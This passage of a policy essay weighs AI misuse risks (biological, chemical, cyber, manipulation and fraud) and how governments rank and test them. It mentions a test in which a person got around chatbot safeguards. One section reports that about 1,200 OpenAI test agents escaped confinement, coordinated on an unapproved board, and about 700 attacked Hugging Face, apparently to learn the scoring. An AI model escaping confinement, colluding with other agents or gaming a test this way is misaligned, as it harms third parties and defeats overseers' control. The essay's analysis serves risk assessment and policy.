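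The test is good evidence that a determined person could get around the safeguards in place in spring 2026, but weak evidence that AI makes such attacks easier. The companies say their products have improved since then. OpenAI gave its newer GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 responses, and the model generally refused more of them or offered something safer. But nobody outside OpenAI verified this, and repeating old requests is an easy test, because a real attacker who was refused would try something else. The companies' monitoring is also in doubt, because one of them suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended.

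The argument for testing conventional attacks as thoroughly as the four listed threats is that conventional attacks are common and sometimes deadlier. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, asks why an angry loner would attempt a biological weapon when he could buy a rifle. The gunman who attacked an Orlando nightclub in 2016 killed 49 people, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters did.

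Even so, total deaths from conventional attacks would have to be very high to rival a pandemic. If AI made possible 20 more conventional attacks a year and each killed ten people, 200 people would die, compared with about 12,000 expected deaths a year that AI adds in Righetti's scenario for biology. An expensive test of what the models know about conventional attacks would change little, since much of the information is already public and older models have it too. Companies can still change whether a model refuses and whether anyone notices a user who keeps asking. Testers can check both cheaply with every release, so conventional attacks deserve equal attention in tests of safeguards but a smaller share of the specialists and long trials.

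American policy already does part of this, because the 2025 AI Action Plan added explosives to its list. Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the GAO's test, is about to chair the Senate's homeland security committee. She plans an early hearing on AI safety and is considering a requirement for more rigorous testing.

### Lone attackers, groups and states

Another criticism is that AI safety work concentrates on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states, organised groups and other weapons. Hersman and Nelson (2026) make this argument in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an article for *Time*. Hersman used to run the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, and Nelson works on biosecurity at a British think tank.

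They point out that making sarin takes different technical steps from making a virus, so testers can learn little about a model's ability in one from its result on the other. They also complain that some companies publish tests on pandemics but nothing detailed on chemical weapons or improvised explosives. Public reports on chemistry are indeed thin. Hersman and Nelson add that AI could help people get around export controls and hide what they are doing, and a test of laboratory knowledge would miss this ability.

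The criticism fits biology much better than the other threats. The largest public laboratory trial used beginners, and Righetti's estimate covers individuals and very small groups. But the scientists in Anthropic's five biological cases were trained, and some worked for state institutions. In cyber, testers and companies already pay close attention to state hackers.

Even Hersman and Nelson's opening example is about an expert. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, took a sealed container to a White House briefing. It held test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if someone assembled them properly, and he said the recipe came from a chatbot. This showed officials how much an expert who knew what to ask could get from an AI model. It was much weaker evidence of what a beginner could do, because a beginner would also have had to judge the recipe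 and carry it out.

Organised groups also deserve attention, because they may have money and a workshop but no one with the right training. The Islamic State controlled territory with millions of people and still made only crude chemical weapons. If limited expertise held it back, a similar group might gain more from AI than a loner who also lacks money and equipment. It is still sensible to start with loners, who are hard for intelligence agencies to find, and to pay less attention to states, which an AI company's safeguards can do little to stop.

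A few capable attackers can also matter more than many incapable ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 loners try each year, each with a 0.01% chance of success, and ten groups try, each with a 2% chance. If AI doubles everyone's chances, the loners account for an extra 0.1 successful attacks a year on average, and the groups for an extra 0.2.

Mauroni agrees that there is too much talk of lone pandemic-makers, but he doubts that the neglected attackers exist. He challenges those who warn about terrorist groups to name one with the ability and intention to make such weapons with AI. He also asks why a state with a biological programme would want a novel AI-designed germ when the known ones would do. His challenge is fair, and it gives testers a reason to use intelligence about actual groups when choosing which ones to imitate. But it doesn't rule out such a group, since Aum Shinrikyo's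 plans surprised almost everyone. A state might also use AI to make a known weapon faster.

Hersman and Nelson also suggest that somebody who explores a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. They give no example, and Aum Shinrikyo did the reverse, turning to sarin after its biological attacks had failed. In either case, companies have reason to watch for people who move between types of weapon, and they could miss these people if a separate team handled each type.

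Testers could answer much of this criticism by replacing the lone students in their trials with small teams. A team with one trained chemist or biologist, a budget and several weeks would resemble an organised group far more closely.

### An attack that nobody ordered

While OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of its AI agents in July 2026, many of them broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

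The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

The attack on Hugging Face was not misuse, because no person wanted it or asked for it. OpenAI had given the agents a practice target to hack. The company may have been careless in how it confined them, but a careless developer calls for different remedies than a malicious user.

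Much of the usual method for judging misuse doesn't work when there is no attacker. Testers can't measure uplift, because there is no person whose performance they can compare with and without AI. Intelligence agencies can't look for intent in advance. Account checks don't help either, because they are meant to catch dangerous customers, and in this case the user was the developer itself.

The cyber tests are still relevant, since an agent that can't break into a network can't do so by accident. But testers also need to know how often an agent leaves its assigned task and whether anything stops it. Suppose an agent strays in one run out of 10,000. A test of 300 runs would have about a 3% chance of including such a case, while a company that made a million runs a year could expect about 100. As agents become better at hacking, more of those 100 runs would do real damage, even if the agents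 strayed no more often.

The EU's Code of Practice deals with this by listing loss of control separately from cyber offence. The category covers situations where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model, whether or not anyone intended harm. A developer that has signed the code must therefore assess the danger even if it trusts all its users.

The American study commissioned in October 2026 covers "model control and accountability", a term the White House has not defined. The same task force plans a system for AI labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around safeguards), according to NDTV. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, has already rejected the idea that an agent's independence frees its developer from accountability: "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk).

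That rule would give companies a reason to be careful, but it doesn't specify how to keep hundreds of agents inside a test. Loss of control should be its own category on the list, with tests of confinement and monitoring as well as skill. Treating it as a branch of cyber misuse would be a mistake, because a company could then pass every check on its customers and still have another incident like the one in July.

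### Manipulation and fraud

Harmful manipulation is the only category in the EU's code with no equivalent on the recent American lists. It means, roughly, using AI to distort the beliefs or behavior of large numbers of people or of a few powerful ones.

The difference probably comes from the law behind each list. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so election interference clearly fits. The American lists grew out of national security powers, and the US Constitution protects much political persuasion, including much that is misleading.

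None of this shows that the danger is small, and researchers can measure it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Evidence of harm outside experiments is weaker. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that more Chinese groups were using its technology for covert operations, but that the operations it found were generally small and reached limited audiences (Insurance Journal (2025)). That is mildly reassuring, though OpenAI could report only what it had detected on its own platform, and the finding is more than a year old. Opinions that change in an experiment may also change back before anyone votes. So the EU is right to require an assessment, but the public evidence doesn't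 yet justify ranking manipulation alongside cyberattacks.

The case for adding fraud to the list is stronger, because the losses are large and already happening. In 2024, Americans reported $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI, mostly from fraud. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* cites an academic study that found AI could cut the cost of phishing (using deceptive messages to steal money or logins) by more than 95%.

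A cut of that size can make it profitable to target people whom criminals used to ignore. Suppose each attempt costs a criminal $10 and a successful one brings in $1,000. The criminal breaks even if one attempt in 100 succeeds. If AI reduces the cost to 50 cents, one in 2,000 is enough. However, the study measured the criminals' costs, and banks' checks may prevent some of the extra attempts from succeeding.

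Leaving fraud off the list is easier to defend on practical grounds than on the size of the harm. Models can already write a convincing message, so testing the next one would be unlikely to change any decision. Banks, telephone companies and the police can do more to reduce the losses. The new American task force seems to be dividing the work this way, since it plans a separate committee on law enforcement and consumer protection that includes the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission.

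### What could distort the ranking

Governments have seldom compared even the dangers they list by how likely the harm is and how large it would be. The Government Accountability Office examined 17 assessments of AI risk by the agencies that protect American critical infrastructure and reported in 2024 that none measured both, according to FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government’s AI risk assessments, watchdog says*. The Department of Homeland Security agreed to improve its guidance. Without such figures, the ranking can depend on which threats are easy to measure, which are most frightening, and which officials can discuss in public.

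Cyber risks are easier to measure than biological ones, because testers get clear results from a cyber range much sooner than from a laboratory trial. More cyber results are therefore published, and alarming ones lead to demands for more cyber tests. If AI made cyberattacks and biological attacks more dangerous at the same rate, officials would learn about the increased danger from cyberattacks first.

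But ease of measurement can't be the main reason cyber ranks high. Persuasion is also easy to measure, and the American lists leave it out. Attackers are using AI against real organisations, which would justify attention to cyber even if the tests were poor. Ease of measurement has probably had more effect on how much officials know about each threat than on which threats they chose.

Worst-case reasoning favours biology. Mauroni relies on Milton Leitenberg, who wrote in 2005 that studies of bioterrorism had used spurious statistics and greatly exaggerated both the consequences and the ease of making a weapon. Mauroni grants that an unrestricted AI model could help with handling, growing and storing a pathogen, but says the big obstacles are getting the right strain and spreading it effectively, and that warnings about AI always leave these out.

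Those obstacles are substantial for a disease like anthrax, but smaller for a contagious one, because people spread it to each other. Scientists can now build some viruses from synthetic DNA, so an attacker doesn't always need an existing sample, though this is the skilled work that beginners in the laboratory trial found hard. Leitenberg's warning about statistics still holds, because the probability of a deliberate pandemic remains very uncertain.

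Mauroni would rather spend money on preparing for the next natural pandemic. He is right that one is much more probable than a biological attack, but disease surveillance and faster vaccines help against both, so the choice is less stark than he suggests. The drawback of worst-case reasoning is clearer in chemistry, where testers have published so little that outsiders cannot tell whether chemical threats deserve their lower priority.

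Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether governments have overrated or underrated a threat. The threshold for a "covered" cyber model is classified, and governments publish little about their biological tests. Comparing threats is harder still. When Homeland Security reported on chemical and biological risks in 2024, the Energy Department was preparing a separate, classified report on AI and nuclear threats, according to FedScoop's *DHS official*. Only people with access to both reports could have compared the threats they covered.

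Outsiders would also have almost no way to know if political pressure had changed a finding. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) describes the American testing centre's informal reporting to the White House, but there is no public evidence that this reporting changed a finding.

Secrecy probably does more lasting damage in biology than in cyber. Actual losses will soon show whether an official has overestimated or underestimated cyberattacks, but a mistaken estimate for a rare biological attack could go uncorrected for decades. Secrecy can be limited, as the GAO's test of chatbots shows. The GAO withheld the prompts and the names of the chatbots that produced each plan, but it published the test's limitations and the companies' objections, so readers could see how far to trust the result.

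### When cyber and biology change places

Whether cyber or biology ranks higher can depend on how many people would attempt a biological attack, which is the only thing that changes in the table. For cyber, suppose AI adds $30 billion a year to the damage from attacks, an invented figure equivalent to three more NotPetyas every year. For biology, suppose AI gives as much help as in Righetti's scenario, where he values the added deaths at roughly $100 billion a year.

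| People who would attempt a biological attack | Added harm from biology, per year | Added harm from cyber, per year | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as Righetti assumes | $100 billion | $30 billion | Biology |
| Half as many | $50 billion | $30 billion | Biology |
| A tenth as many | $10 billion | $30 billion | Cyber |

Biology falls behind if the number of would-be attackers is less than about a third of what Righetti assumes. Nobody can rule this out, because so few people have tried such an attack that an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

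Testing models can't determine that number, but it can help check another assumption behind the table, that AI helps attackers this much. An official who saw only a one in five chance that it does would count biology at $20 billion instead of $100 billion, and would also rank cyber first. A larger laboratory trial with current models could raise or lower that estimate a lot, which is a good reason to fund one even while cyberattacks do more visible damage.

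Chemical and nuclear weapons stay well below both in this comparison. Ten more attacks a year as deadly as the one in Tokyo would kill 140 people, and an added 0.1% annual chance of a nuclear explosion that killed 100,000 would mean 100 expected deaths. At Righetti's value for a life, each comes to about $1 billion a year, though a nuclear explosion would do enormous damage besides the deaths. If AI raised Americans' reported internet crime losses by half, it would add about $8 billion. Expected harm alone would put fraud first, so the case for testing models for chemical and nuclear risks before fraud has to rest on what a test could still reveal and prevent.
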